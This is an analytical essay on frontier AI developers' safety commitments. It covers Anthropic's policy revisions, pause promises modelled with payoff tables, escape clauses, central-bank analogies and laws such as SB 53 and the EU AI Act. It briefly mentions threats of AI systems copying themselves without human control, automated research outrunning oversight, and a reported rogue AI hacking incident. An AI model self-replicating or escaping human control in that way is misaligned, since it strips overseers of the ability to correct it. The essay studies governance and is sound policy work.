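All five developers could also make the same argument at once. Each could truthfully call its own share small, and together they would keep running the whole 9.6 percent. Anthropic once rejected this reasoning, writing in a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy, Version 1.0* that other companies' dangerous models did not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. It gave avoiding a "race to the bottom" as the reason.

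The second step depends on how long the pause lasts and how far ahead the developer is. A developer with a three-month lead can pause for six weeks and still be ahead. Karnofsky was thinking of much longer pauses. The old policy seemed to require protection against state-backed thieves at higher levels, and he expected that this could mean stopping "potentially for years". He also thinks some companies close behind the leaders would see a lone pause as an opportunity.

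One reply to the essay objects that a careful developer arguably stops being careful if it keeps up with a reckless rival by moving just as fast. The objection is fair, although a developer could match a rival's speed and still spend more on safeguards.

A pause also doesn't have to cut off all income. In 2023, Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford one, and to let its partners keep using the models they already had. That would probably have worked for a few months, but customers would have started to leave once rivals' models were clearly better.

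### A pause as a warning to governments

A lone pause might still be worthwhile if it led governments to restrain everyone. When Anthropic announced the 2026 rewrite, it said it had once hoped to do something similar on reaching a threshold, by applying its own safeguards and using the evidence to urge other companies and governments to act. A pause would also be a more credible warning than a worrying report, as Williams and Freund argued.

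Karnofsky gives three reasons for doubt. First, a company may lose the ability to show that its models are safe long before it can persuade others that they are dangerous. Second, in the political climate of early 2026, pausing alone would have made Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist" and helped its rivals recruit and raise money. Third, a company may be more persuasive in calling for regulation when it is winning, just as an offer of a draw is more credible from the player who is ahead.

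The first reason is strong for biology, where Anthropic still had no clear answer nine months after it activated ASL-3. It is weaker for cybersecurity, where the UK AI Security Institute's tests of OpenAI's Astra models gave a clear result. The second reason had weakened somewhat by July 2026, when more than a thousand employees of AI companies, including some of their leaders, publicly asked for ways to slow development. The third supports acting while still in the lead more than it supports never pausing.

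Karnofsky accepts that a unilateral pause might one day be right, but does not think anyone can specify the circumstances well enough to commit to one now. He has written a private document about what those circumstances might be. It can guide Anthropic's decisions, but because it is private, it cannot affect what rivals or governments expect.

### What a promise can do before it falls due

Another reply to the essay defends the old promise as a form of deterrence. During the Cold War, countries threatened to retaliate against a nuclear attack to prevent one, even though retaliating afterwards would have done them no good. On this view, Anthropic made its promise to stop a race from developing, so it is irrelevant that pausing looks unwise once the race is under way.

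Comparing a pause to retaliation is flawed because retaliation hurts the attacker, while a lone pause usually helps the rival. To deter rivals from racing, a developer would have to threaten to race too, by promising to pause if they pause and continue if they continue. An unconditional promise to pause contains no such threat, so it can only reassure rivals who would like to slow down themselves.

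The evidence is mixed on whether people believed the promise. Oliver Habryka, a critic quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Others never believed it. The defender of deterrence also points out that a promise that was not credible failed, which does not show that a credible one would have failed. That is correct, but someone would have had to make the promise credible, for example by attaching a large penalty to breaking it.

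Mowshowitz adds that anyone whose promise depends on what others do should say so from the start. If the purpose of going first is to get others to follow, a clear condition gives them more reason to do so. He also thinks withdrawing the promise made it harder to reach later agreements among companies and governments, because it endorsed the view that cooperation is impossible.

### When a conditional promise helps

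Whether a conditional promise works depends on what each developer would do if it knew the other would pause. In the tables below, developers A and B each choose whether to pause. The numbers are invented. A's result comes first in each cell, and higher is better. In the first table, each developer prefers to pause if the other does.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 10, 10 | 0, 7 |
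| A continues | 7, 0 | 4, 4 |

If A is sure that B will pause, A gets 10 by pausing and 7 by continuing, so it pauses. If A is sure that B will continue, it continues too, because 4 is better than 0. Both outcomes are stable, and fear alone can keep the developers in the worse one. If p is the chance that B pauses, A should pause when

10p > 7p + 4(1 − p),

which means when p is above 4/7, or about 57 percent. A conditional promise is useful here because it can raise p, and neither side wants to break it once the other has paused. Even an unconditional promise by A would work if B believed it.

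The only change in the second table is that continuing while the other pauses is worth 13 instead of 7, perhaps because the winner takes most of the market.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 10, 10 | 0, 13 |
| A continues | 13, 0 | 4, 4 |

The developers now face a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by continuing, no matter what the other does, although both would prefer a joint pause to a race. If A promises unconditionally to pause, B gets its best result and A gets its worst. A conditional promise also fails unless something enforces it, because each side gains 3 by breaking it after the other has paused.

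A penalty can change this. If a developer that continues while the other pauses is certain to lose 6, its payoff falls from 13 to 7 and the second table becomes the same as the first. If inspectors catch only half of all violations, the penalty has to be 12 to have the same effect. Repeated dealings between the developers could provide part of that penalty, but not if both expect this race to be the last one that matters.

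Karnofsky argues that because some companies would welcome a rival's pause, the present situation is not a prisoner's dilemma. But the companies in the second table would also welcome a rival's pause. A company that preferred a race to a joint pause, say because it valued the race at 11 instead of 4, would be a more serious problem. It would refuse even a perfectly enforced agreement, and only a government could make it stop.

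Adding developers makes agreement harder. Suppose the first table describes one developer's choice against a group of rivals, and any rival that continues spoils the pause. If each rival is independently 90 percent likely to pause, the chance that all of them do is 59 percent with five rivals, just above the 57 percent needed for the developer to pause. With six rivals, the chance falls to 53 percent, so the developer continues.

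### The clauses about competitors

In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind described some of its protections as recommendations for the industry, and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too. A year later, Anthropic similarly distinguished its own plans from its recommendations for the industry.

| Clause | When it applies | What follows |
|---|---|---|
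| Anthropic, 2023 | An extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe | It may loosen its limits, but only in consultation with governments |
| Anthropic, 2024 | A rival has passed a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards, and so poses a serious risk | It may lower its safeguards, but must admit the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
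| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protections | It may leave some of its own out |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards | It may adjust its safeguards if it says so, adds no meaningful risk and stays stricter than the rival |
| Anthropic, 2026, when it leads | It has, or soon will have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no rival soon will | It must delay until it can show that the risk is contained or it no longer has a significant lead |
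| Anthropic, 2026, when rivals are careful | It has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can show that the risk is contained | It must match them, with delay if needed |
| Anthropic, 2026, when a rival has a better safeguard | One rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | It must make a significant effort to match it, but need not delay |

The first four clauses release a developer from a duty, and the last three create one. Anthropic's 2023 exception was by far the hardest to use. The 2024 footnote let Anthropic act first and lobby afterwards, and a forecast about a rival was enough to invoke it.

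METR had suggested a more demanding clause in 2023, which Karnofsky quotes. A developer would first have to exhaust other ways of preventing the danger, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would then have to tell its staff, board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its work was no longer safe. In Flood and Isard's terms, this escape clause would have been costly to use. Karnofsky now thinks the proposal assumed clearer evidence of danger than tests have provided.

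OpenAI's requirement to stay stricter than the rival prevents a complete race to the bottom, but still allows its safeguards to weaken considerably. If OpenAI's safeguards rate 10 on some scale and a careless rival's rate 3, OpenAI could in principle fall to 4 if it judged the added risk small. Another developer with the same clause could then do the same.

Anthropic's 2026 promise to match careful rivals has the opposite weakness, since it does not apply if even one rival with a highly capable model is careless. The promise about better safeguards requires only one rival with good safeguards, so it will probably apply more often, but it never requires a delay.

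### Who judges whether a clause applies

In each case the developer itself makes the judgement, usually without enough information to do it well. It can test a rival's released model but sees little of the rival's internal models or security. Karnofsky gives this as the main reason for not making the 2026 commitments stricter, and describes them as more a signal of Anthropic's intentions than a solution to the coordination problem.

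Two developers using Anthropic's wording could easily end up in the bottom right cell of the first table. Each would be willing to match the other's precautions but would wait for strong evidence, and if neither published any, both would carry on. Karnofsky expects that if Anthropic could show its models were safe from catastrophic misalignment, it would publish the evidence or share it privately with the parties concerned, which would help if its rivals did the same.

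An outside evaluator working inside several companies could report whether each one met an agreed condition without revealing how. METR already has unusual access to Anthropic, but to determine whether a clause about competitors applies, it would need comparable access to all of them.

### From company promises to common red lines

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed in Seoul in May 2024, were the first broad attempt at a common promise. The signers included Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu AI. Each agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. In the extreme case, each promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

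The Seoul text makes no exception for when rivals are careless, so it is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's later view that it cannot commit alone to what safety requires. But the commitments are voluntary, and although the companies agreed on a common procedure, each sets its own thresholds, which leaves plenty of room for interpretation.

Governments made less progress. At the same summit, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work together on thresholds for severe risks. The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, ended without any thresholds, and the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign its declaration.

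In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, issued the Global Call for AI Red Lines during the United Nations General Assembly. They asked governments to agree on enforceable international red lines by the end of 2026. They left the choice of lines to governments, but their examples included giving AI control of nuclear weapons and letting systems copy themselves without human control.

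The American and Chinese presidents had already come close to the first of these in November 2024, when they affirmed that people should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. That line was easy to accept because neither country was giving up anything it wanted. They set up no inspections. The European Union has banned some uses of AI, such as social scoring, but only within its own market. A limit on developing more capable models would be much harder to agree on, because both companies and governments want those models.

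### The employees' letter of July 2026

The letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) addressed this harder kind of limit. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported the signature count on 28 July, and the total later reached 1,171. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warned that automating AI research could make progress too fast for people to understand or control the results, and that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

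Employees at major AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) presented the statement as a call to slow AI development, but the signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet and named no threshold at which anyone should.

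The letter is still useful evidence about the payoffs. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment that no actor was willing to stop alone and that they had to coordinate. Someone with that view would prefer a joint pause to a race, a preference that appears in both tables. But the signers spoke for themselves and gave up very little by signing. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government became involved. Whether companies do this would be a better test of what they want.

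One critic of the 2026 rewrite had complained that Anthropic was not signing public statements that it would pause if everyone else did. The July letter, which Amodei signed, partly met this complaint. It supported building the means for a joint slowdown but did not commit Anthropic to using them.

### What a shared line adds

A shared line reduces what a developer loses by keeping its promise, because its rivals have to stop too. It can also replace several private judgements with one. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough. It also wants countries to use similar standards of evidence, so that developers do not gain from working where the standards are most lenient.

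A credible safety regime would also reduce the security its members need. Anthropic recommends that developers with highly capable models protect them against the strongest attackers outside such a regime, so members would not have to treat one another as threats to their model weights. If the main state-backed attackers joined, the security standard that Anthropic says it cannot commit to alone might become much easier to meet.

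All this depends on including every developer close enough to take the lead. If a red line left out one strong company, the others would have the same reason to drop out that Anthropic gave in February.

### What verification would need

Inspectors would have to establish who has enough computing power to cross the line, what they are using it for, and whether any model has already crossed. Finding the computing power is the easiest task, because large data centres are hard to hide and inspectors can count their chips. Establishing its use is harder, since the same chips can train a model, serve customers or run thousands of research agents. A limit on very large training runs would therefore be easier to check than a limit on automated research, which was the main worry of the signers of the July letter. Establishing whether a model has crossed the line requires tests like those that developers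 already find difficult, and a copied model may be running somewhere the inspectors do not know about.

In the second payoff table, a developer gains 3 by breaking the agreement, so a penalty of 4 would deter violations only if inspectors caught more than three-quarters of them. Inspectors would also have to act quickly, because an inspection every six months could come too late if three months of secret work is enough to gain a decisive lead.

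Agreements between governments are also vulnerable to changes in a government's incentives and aims. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines the related problem of how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. A government's aims can also change, especially once it has the chance to dominate others, so even a sincere promise may not reassure other countries.

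Patell and Guest therefore consider steps that would make the feared action difficult or impossible, as well as penalties for taking it. For an agreement to pause, the equivalent might be technical limits built into AI chips. These would still work if a government changed its mind, but someone would first have to develop limits that a determined state could not remove. Patell and Guest also point out that countries may not need complete reassurance. A rival that doubts whether AI can deliver a decisive advantage may accept weaker guarantees, so governments may reach an agreement more easily while that doubt remains.

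## Who may change a threshold, and what enforces it

An AI developer can usually amend a threshold it finds inconvenient, so the value of its promise depends on who must agree to an amendment, how much warning they give, and what the developer loses if it ignores the written commitment. Many governments dealt with similar questions about central banks in the 1980s and 1990s by dividing the work. In Britain, for example, the government sets the inflation target, the central bank chooses how to reach it, and a statistics office measures the result. An AI developer still does most of this work itself.

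### Delegation and contracts

In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed that governments hand monetary policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. People then expect less inflation, so inflation is lower. But the banker also does too little in a crisis. Rogoff concluded that the ideal banker is stricter on inflation than society but still cares about jobs.

In 1995, Carl Walsh proposed a contract for central bankers. Under it, a banker who shares society's view of inflation loses a fixed amount, in pay or in some other way, for each percentage point of inflation.

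Rogoff's and Walsh's bankers can be compared in Barro and Gordon's model, using the numbers from the earlier example of escape clauses. A point of surprise inflation is worth 2 in an ordinary year and 6 in a crisis, which comes one year in ten. Rogoff's banker acts as if inflation were five times as harmful as it is, which is the best multiple in this example. Walsh's banker loses 2.4 for each point of inflation, the average value of a point of surprise inflation. Lower numbers in the last column are better, and they leave out the banker's own penalty.

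| Arrangement | Inflation in an ordinary year | Inflation in a crisis year | Average cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| No promise | 2 | 6 | 2.16 |
| Rigid promise of zero inflation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rogoff's strict banker | 0.4 | 1.2 | −0.14 |
| Costly escape clause | 0 | 6 | −0.36 |
| Walsh's contract | −0.4 | 3.6 | −0.72 |

Walsh's penalty lowers inflation by the same 2.4 points every year. It removes the bias towards inflation but leaves the response to a crisis intact, so inflation is still 4 points higher in a crisis than in an ordinary year. Rogoff's banker raises it by only 0.8 points. No arrangement does better than Walsh's penalty in this model.

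An AI company that gives a cautious safety officer the final decision is using something like Rogoff's idea, and this works only if the company cannot easily overrule or replace the officer. Walsh's contract requires an outsider who can measure the result and collect the penalty.

New Zealand came close to such a contract. Under a 1989 law, the finance minister and the governor of the central bank signed a public agreement on inflation, and the government could dismiss a governor who performed badly. Inflation went slightly above the agreed range in the mid-1990s, but the governor kept his job. The range proved easier to change. It started at 0 to 2 percent and became 0 to 3 percent in 1996 and 1 to 3 percent in 2002, according to *A Theory of Dynamic Inflation Targets* (Clayton and Schaab, 2022). Both changes allowed more inflation, but the governor could not make either alone.

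The British system has a much milder penalty. The finance minister sets the target in a published remit, which the Bank of England cannot amend. If inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the target, the governor must write an open letter explaining why and what the Bank will do about it. The governor wrote the first letter in April 2007, when inflation was 3.1 percent, and had written fourteen by early 2012. The letters did not prevent the misses, some of which the Bank had good reason to tolerate. But the official figures determined when a letter was due, so the Bank could not avoid one by deciding that inflation was close enough to target.

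### Revising a target one period ahead

Clayton and Schaab study a central bank that knows more about the economy than the government or the public does. If the economy changes in a lasting way, the best inflation target changes too, and the bank is the first to know. But if the bank can revise its target whenever it likes, it can excuse any miss by changing the target.

Their solution is to let the bank revise its own target, but only for the next period. In each period the bank pays a penalty of

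p × (π − τ),

where π is inflation, τ is the target and p is the penalty per point. The bank chose both τ and p one period earlier and can no longer change them. If the penalty is right, the bank behaves as well as one that could commit to the best plan from the start.

A central bank is tempted to break an inflation promise because firms have already set their prices in reliance on it. But firms have not yet set their prices for the next period. If the bank raises next year's target from 2 to 3 percent, they expect higher inflation and start raising prices now. The bank therefore faces higher inflation as soon as it announces the looser target.

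The bank could also try to mislead people. Suppose it knows that inflation of 3 percent will be best next year but announces a target of 2 percent to get firms to hold their prices down today. Next year it will miss the target by a point and incur a penalty of p. Clayton and Schaab show that, under the right penalty, the gain and the loss cancel out, so the bank has no reason to lie.

A period in this model can be long. In a version where people look further ahead, Clayton and Schaab find that almost all the promises that matter fall within five years. They think this supports a five-year review like the Bank of Canada's. More generally, notice should last about as long as people rely on the promise.

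### Who can change Anthropic's policy

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no veto. Anthropic must publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect, so it can change its policy without advance notice.

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and put it into effect the same day. Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had been pushing for the change for about a year. He accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it had irrevocably bound itself to its earlier commitments.

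Anthropic's responsible scaling officer has several roles that would be safer divided among different people. Besides proposing changes to the policy, the officer interprets it, approves decisions to develop or release models, and receives reports of possible violations. Staff can report anonymously, and the recipients they can choose from include at least one executive who does not answer to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, one of those recipients must be a board member. The board gets a summary of all reports every quarter. If a report proves correct and involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must tell the board promptly, but it only "may" tell the public.

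About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. The reviewer could confirm that the board had approved a weaker threshold but would not judge whether the threshold was too weak.

Anthropic's archive makes changes to its policy fairly easy to trace. In May 2026 the policy page linked to every version since 2023, with marked-up comparisons for four of them. It had no comparison for versions 2.0 and 3.0, the two largest rewrites, or for version 2.1, in which Anthropic dropped a promise about future tests. A comparison would have been useful for version 2.1, though not much help for the complete rewrites.

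Anthropic also keeps old versions of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, and its Risk Reports must discuss changed and missed goals. It promises to "strive to avoid" lowering a goal merely because it cannot meet it. As with the Bank of England's open letters, Anthropic may miss a goal but must explain why. But Anthropic writes both the goals and the explanations, and Williams and Freund note that the new documents still rely largely on self-reporting.

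At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decisions under the Preparedness Framework, and the board can reverse them. Neither company needs an outsider's consent to weaken its framework.

### What the law does when a framework changes

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. It applies mainly to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), these developers must publish their frontier AI frameworks and comply with them. A voluntary promise can therefore become a legal duty for as long as the developer keeps it in its framework.

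The law is much less strict about a developer changing its framework. According to another firm, DLA Piper (2025), the developer must publish a "material modification", with a justification, within 30 days. The justification does not have to be a good one. DLA Piper also notes that the law does not define "material modification", so it is unclear whether the term covers Anthropic's narrowing of its research threshold in April 2026, which Anthropic described as mostly clarification.

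If breaches are penalized but amendments are not, a developer that expects to miss a strict requirement can avoid the penalty by relaxing the requirement first, and one writing its first framework has a reason to keep it vague. A developer can also keep its legal commitments in a separate document from its voluntary ones. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and addresses SB 53 in a separate compliance framework, so breaching the policy does not automatically breach the framework.

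SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek them. In the earlier invented example, a developer paused at a cost of $400 million because it expected carrying on to cost $416 million, partly because of a possible $100 million legal penalty. If that penalty were $1 million instead, the expected cost of carrying on would be about $366 million, and the developer would not pause.

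California's actions against OpenAI are the most prominent enforcement so far, but they do not concern a weakened framework. In August 2026 the attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He served an investigative subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November he sued, alleging that OpenAI had misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

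Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the hack. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill and signed this narrower one. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both, called that a mistake.

The law also protects some whistleblowers, who may be the only people able to reveal that a company has ignored its own framework. But late amendments narrowed who qualifies, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The special protections mainly cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks. An engineer on another team who saw a skipped test might have to rely on more general laws.

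New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Its requirements are broadly similar to California's. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has also passed a law, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups all three laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California was still working out how to apply its law in late 2026, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that its choices will affect AI governance elsewhere.

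The European Union can impose much larger penalties. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but a developer can use it to show compliance with the mandatory AI Act. A developer that signs the Code's safety chapter must send the EU's AI Office each updated framework within five business days of confirming it, along with a record of what changed and why. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict or recall a model. These powers took effect in August 2026, so the Commission has had little time to use them.

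For a developer with revenue of $30 billion, a 3 percent fine would be $900 million. In the same example, the expected cost of carrying on would rise to $816 million, and the developer would pause. It would still carry on if the race were worth $20 billion and pausing cost $2.4 billion. The Commission would also have to show that the developer had breached the AI Act, not merely relaxed its framework.

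| Law | What a developer must do after weakening its framework | Maximum fine | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish material changes and a justification within 30 days | $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Broadly similar | $1 million, then $3 million | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Send the AI Office the new text and reasons within five business days | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Commission can fine since August 2026 |

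### What investors can enforce

Since its stock market listing in November 2026, Anthropic has also had to answer to investors for what it tells them about safety. If it told them that it followed a safety procedure and secretly did not, it could be liable under securities law, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission could impose penalties.

Securities law does not stop a company from openly weakening a framework. It also protects companies more when their promises are vague than when they are specific, because American courts often treat a phrase such as "committed to safety" as too general for a reasonable investor to rely on. A company's lawyers may therefore advise it to replace a numerical threshold with a general aim.

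Investors also generally recover money only if they have lost some. If a company quietly skips a costly pause and its share price rises, its investors have little to claim for, and the people it has endangered have no claim as investors. Securities law is therefore better suited to enforcing honest disclosure about safety than to enforcing safe conduct.

### Amodei's proposals of November 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic asked for stricter laws, with civil penalties tied to global revenue that would rise with repeated violations, according to Quartz (2026). It also wanted state laws to stay in force unless Congress passed a law at least as rigorous.

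Amodei's November essay goes further. It proposes five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*:

- Developers would assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using it internally.
- The government or licensed testers would test models and could block their release or further training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, much as bank supervisors do.
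- Developers would wait before using a significantly stronger model to improve the next one.
- Capability thresholds would block the training or deployment of models whose safety and security had not kept pace.

The second and fifth principles would change the most, because a developer could no longer escape a threshold by rewriting its own policy. On the same day, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed a similar idea, calling for shared limits and for developers to prove their safeguards before crossing the next threshold, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

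Amodei suggested a waiting period of 60 to 90 days in the law, but Anthropic adopted one of 14 days for itself. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributed the difference to commercial pressure. If a developer finished a new model every four months, a 14-day wait would lengthen each cycle by at most about 12 percent, compared with up to 50 percent for a 60-day wait and 75 percent for a 90-day wait. The actual delay would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model. Anthropic also exempts safety and security work from its wait.

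In *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Constantin (2026) reported that Amodei called the waiting period an experiment that might grow longer. That description is honest, but it also leaves Anthropic free to shorten the period. Amodei hopes to formalize the company's voluntary steps over time.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use rules to protect themselves from competition. He argued that big developers can absorb the fixed costs but that the system would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. The objection about small models is much weaker if the rules apply only near the frontier. But a start-up trying to reach the frontier would still face the full cost just as it became a serious rival. Exempting smaller models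 would also leave out some that worry safety advocates, because people can download and modify them.

Another critic, the political communication scholar David Karpf, thinks Amodei cannot align his moral concerns with his company's interests. Amodei's September essay compared outside evaluators to bank supervisors. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replied that bank supervisors are effective only because they are backed by serious government penalties. The November plan largely reflects this point by giving testers the power to block models. But VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after the first essay. The developers had signed a voluntary accord at the White House in late September, agreeing to police themselves.

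### Costly commitments

Until a law exists, a developer can try to show that it is serious by accepting a cost that an insincere company would refuse. Suppose a reputation for caution is worth $200 million to any developer. A six-week delay costs a careful developer $150 million, because it would have done much of the security work anyway, and costs a careless one $350 million. Only the careful developer gains by delaying, so others can tell which kind a company is by whether it delays.

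If the announcement also raises either company's value by $300 million, the careless developer gains $150 million overall by delaying, so outsiders can no longer tell the two companies apart.

Anthropic's delay in November may have been this kind of weak signal. The company's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement, according to Nolan. The rise is hard to interpret because rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption, and investors may have been relieved that no incident had caused the delay. Anthropic also gave up some research capacity, having already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and begun moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders. These moves are probably a better sign of its priorities than the delay alone, although it could reverse them.

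A financial bond would be a firmer commitment. The developer would deposit money with an independent trustee, who would give it to charity if the developer broke its framework. In the earlier example, where the developer thought the race was 80 percent likely to be decisive, a total penalty of about $654 million was enough to make it pause. A bond could impose a penalty that large without a new law. But the trustee would need a clear rule and access to the facts, and someone other than the developer would have to decide whether a breach had occurred. Obstfeld's work on exchange rates suggests that the executives who make the decision should bear some of the loss, for example through their own shares.

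### Notice periods and older versions

A notice period would apply Clayton and Schaab's idea directly, because a developer could weaken its framework only for the future. The table applies two possible notice periods to Anthropic's changes. For the first change, the relevant event is when Anthropic activated ASL-3 on 22 May 2025. For the others, it is when the company declared on 10 November 2026 that it had met its automated-research threshold.

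| Change | Published | Effective after 90 days' notice | Effective after one year's notice | Notice that would have kept the old terms in force at the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More insiders excluded from ASL-3 security | 14 May 2025 | 12 August 2025 | 14 May 2026 | Either |
| General promise to pause dropped | 24 February 2026 | 25 May 2026 | 24 February 2027 | One year only |
| Research threshold narrowed | 8 July 2026 | 6 October 2026 | 8 July 2027 | One year only |

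A ninety-day notice period would therefore have mattered only for the change made eight days before Anthropic needed the new terms. Developers can often see a threshold coming several months ahead, so a notice period has to be longer than that to bind them.

Anthropic might have acted earlier if it had known it would need to give a year's notice. If it had announced the change when Karnofsky began arguing to end the pause commitment, the commitment would still have ended at about the same time, but employees, customers and lawmakers would have had a year to respond.

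Developers could instead judge each model by the version of the policy in force when testing began. This is simpler than a notice period and would have held Anthropic to the older security standard in May 2025, if it had started testing that model before 14 May. But the developer could choose which version applies by testing an early copy or delaying the tests. The start of the main training run would be a better reference point, because computing records can establish the date. Months of further training could still leave a model under very old rules, so the developer would need to switch to the current version after a stated gain in capability.

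### Harder to loosen than to tighten

Neither a notice period nor an old version of the framework should delay a stricter safeguard. The framework could let the chief executive tighten a threshold immediately but require approval from the board and the Trust, and a published explanation, to loosen one. This would make loosening harder, roughly as Flood and Isard recommended for escape clauses.

Someone would have to classify each change as loosening or tightening, and many changes do both. Anthropic's 2024 switch from fixed tests to an argued case was one of these. The safest rule is probably to treat a change as loosening if it would allow any action that the old text prohibited.

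A one-way rule can also discourage tightening. Haubrich and Ritter found that a government puts off a commitment it cannot undo, and a developer might similarly refuse to try a 14-day wait if it could never go back. Trial commitments with a fixed end date would help. The developer would have to keep the stricter rule until that date but could then drop it without following the loosening procedure.

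### An outside body that declares the crossing

These rules are of little use if the developer can decide that it has not reached the threshold. An outside body could decide instead, as the national statistics office in effect did for the Bank of England. That body would need access to internal models, funding independent of the developer, and the right to publish its decision.

It would also need a rule for unclear evidence, since METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic had a wide range that independence would not have narrowed. If the rule required developers to prove they were below the threshold, those that believed they were would gain from better measurement.

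An outside body can make mistakes too, so a developer should be able to appeal. The restriction should generally stay in place during the appeal, or the developer could use the process to finish and release a model. No one who helps the developer write its framework should judge the appeal, because they may be reluctant to find that their own threshold was badly drafted.

### Whether binding rules lock in mistakes

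The main objection to binding thresholds is that nobody knows enough about advanced AI to write good rules in advance. The Federal Reserve's 2020 guidance shows that an institution can feel bound by conditions that no longer suit the economy. A statute may be even harder to correct, because political institutions move slowly. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares them to Treebeard, the slow-speaking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

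Clayton and Schaab's result answers part of the objection, because a promise can be binding now and still be revised for the future. A developer that learns a threshold is wrong can correct it for models it has not yet trained, but not for a model awaiting release, when it is hardest to tell a correction from an attempt to avoid the commitment. Legislators could do something similar by fixing the procedure in law and letting a regulator revise the thresholds with notice.

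The result applies only partly to AI. In the model, announcing a looser target for next year hurts the central bank immediately, because firms raise their prices. A developer that announces a looser threshold for next year may lose little today. If staff and customers do not object, it could loosen its framework every year with proper notice. Someone else would therefore have to approve the change or penalize the developer for making it.

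The model also relies on a government that can impose the right penalty in the next period. A developer that expects to gain a decisive lead before then may not care about the penalty. A developer and its regulator may also disagree about what an AI model can do, whereas inflation is a published number.

The hardest problem is how much notice to give before a change takes effect. The notice period should be long enough to protect people who rely on the promise, which may mean years for an employee who joined because of it. But knowledge about AI can become outdated in months, so a developer would sometimes discover during the notice period that the old rule was useless or even harmful. The developer would therefore need an escape clause, which should cover only that rule and require an outside body's consent and a public explanation.

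Anthropic later judged its first autonomy trigger too strict. If changing the trigger had required a year's notice, and a model had reached it during that year, Anthropic would have had to install ASL-3 safeguards. That would have been wasteful but bearable, since Anthropic later found the cost of ASL-3 reasonable. Having to halt for a year because of a mistaken threshold could be far more damaging, so the escape clause matters most for promises to pause.
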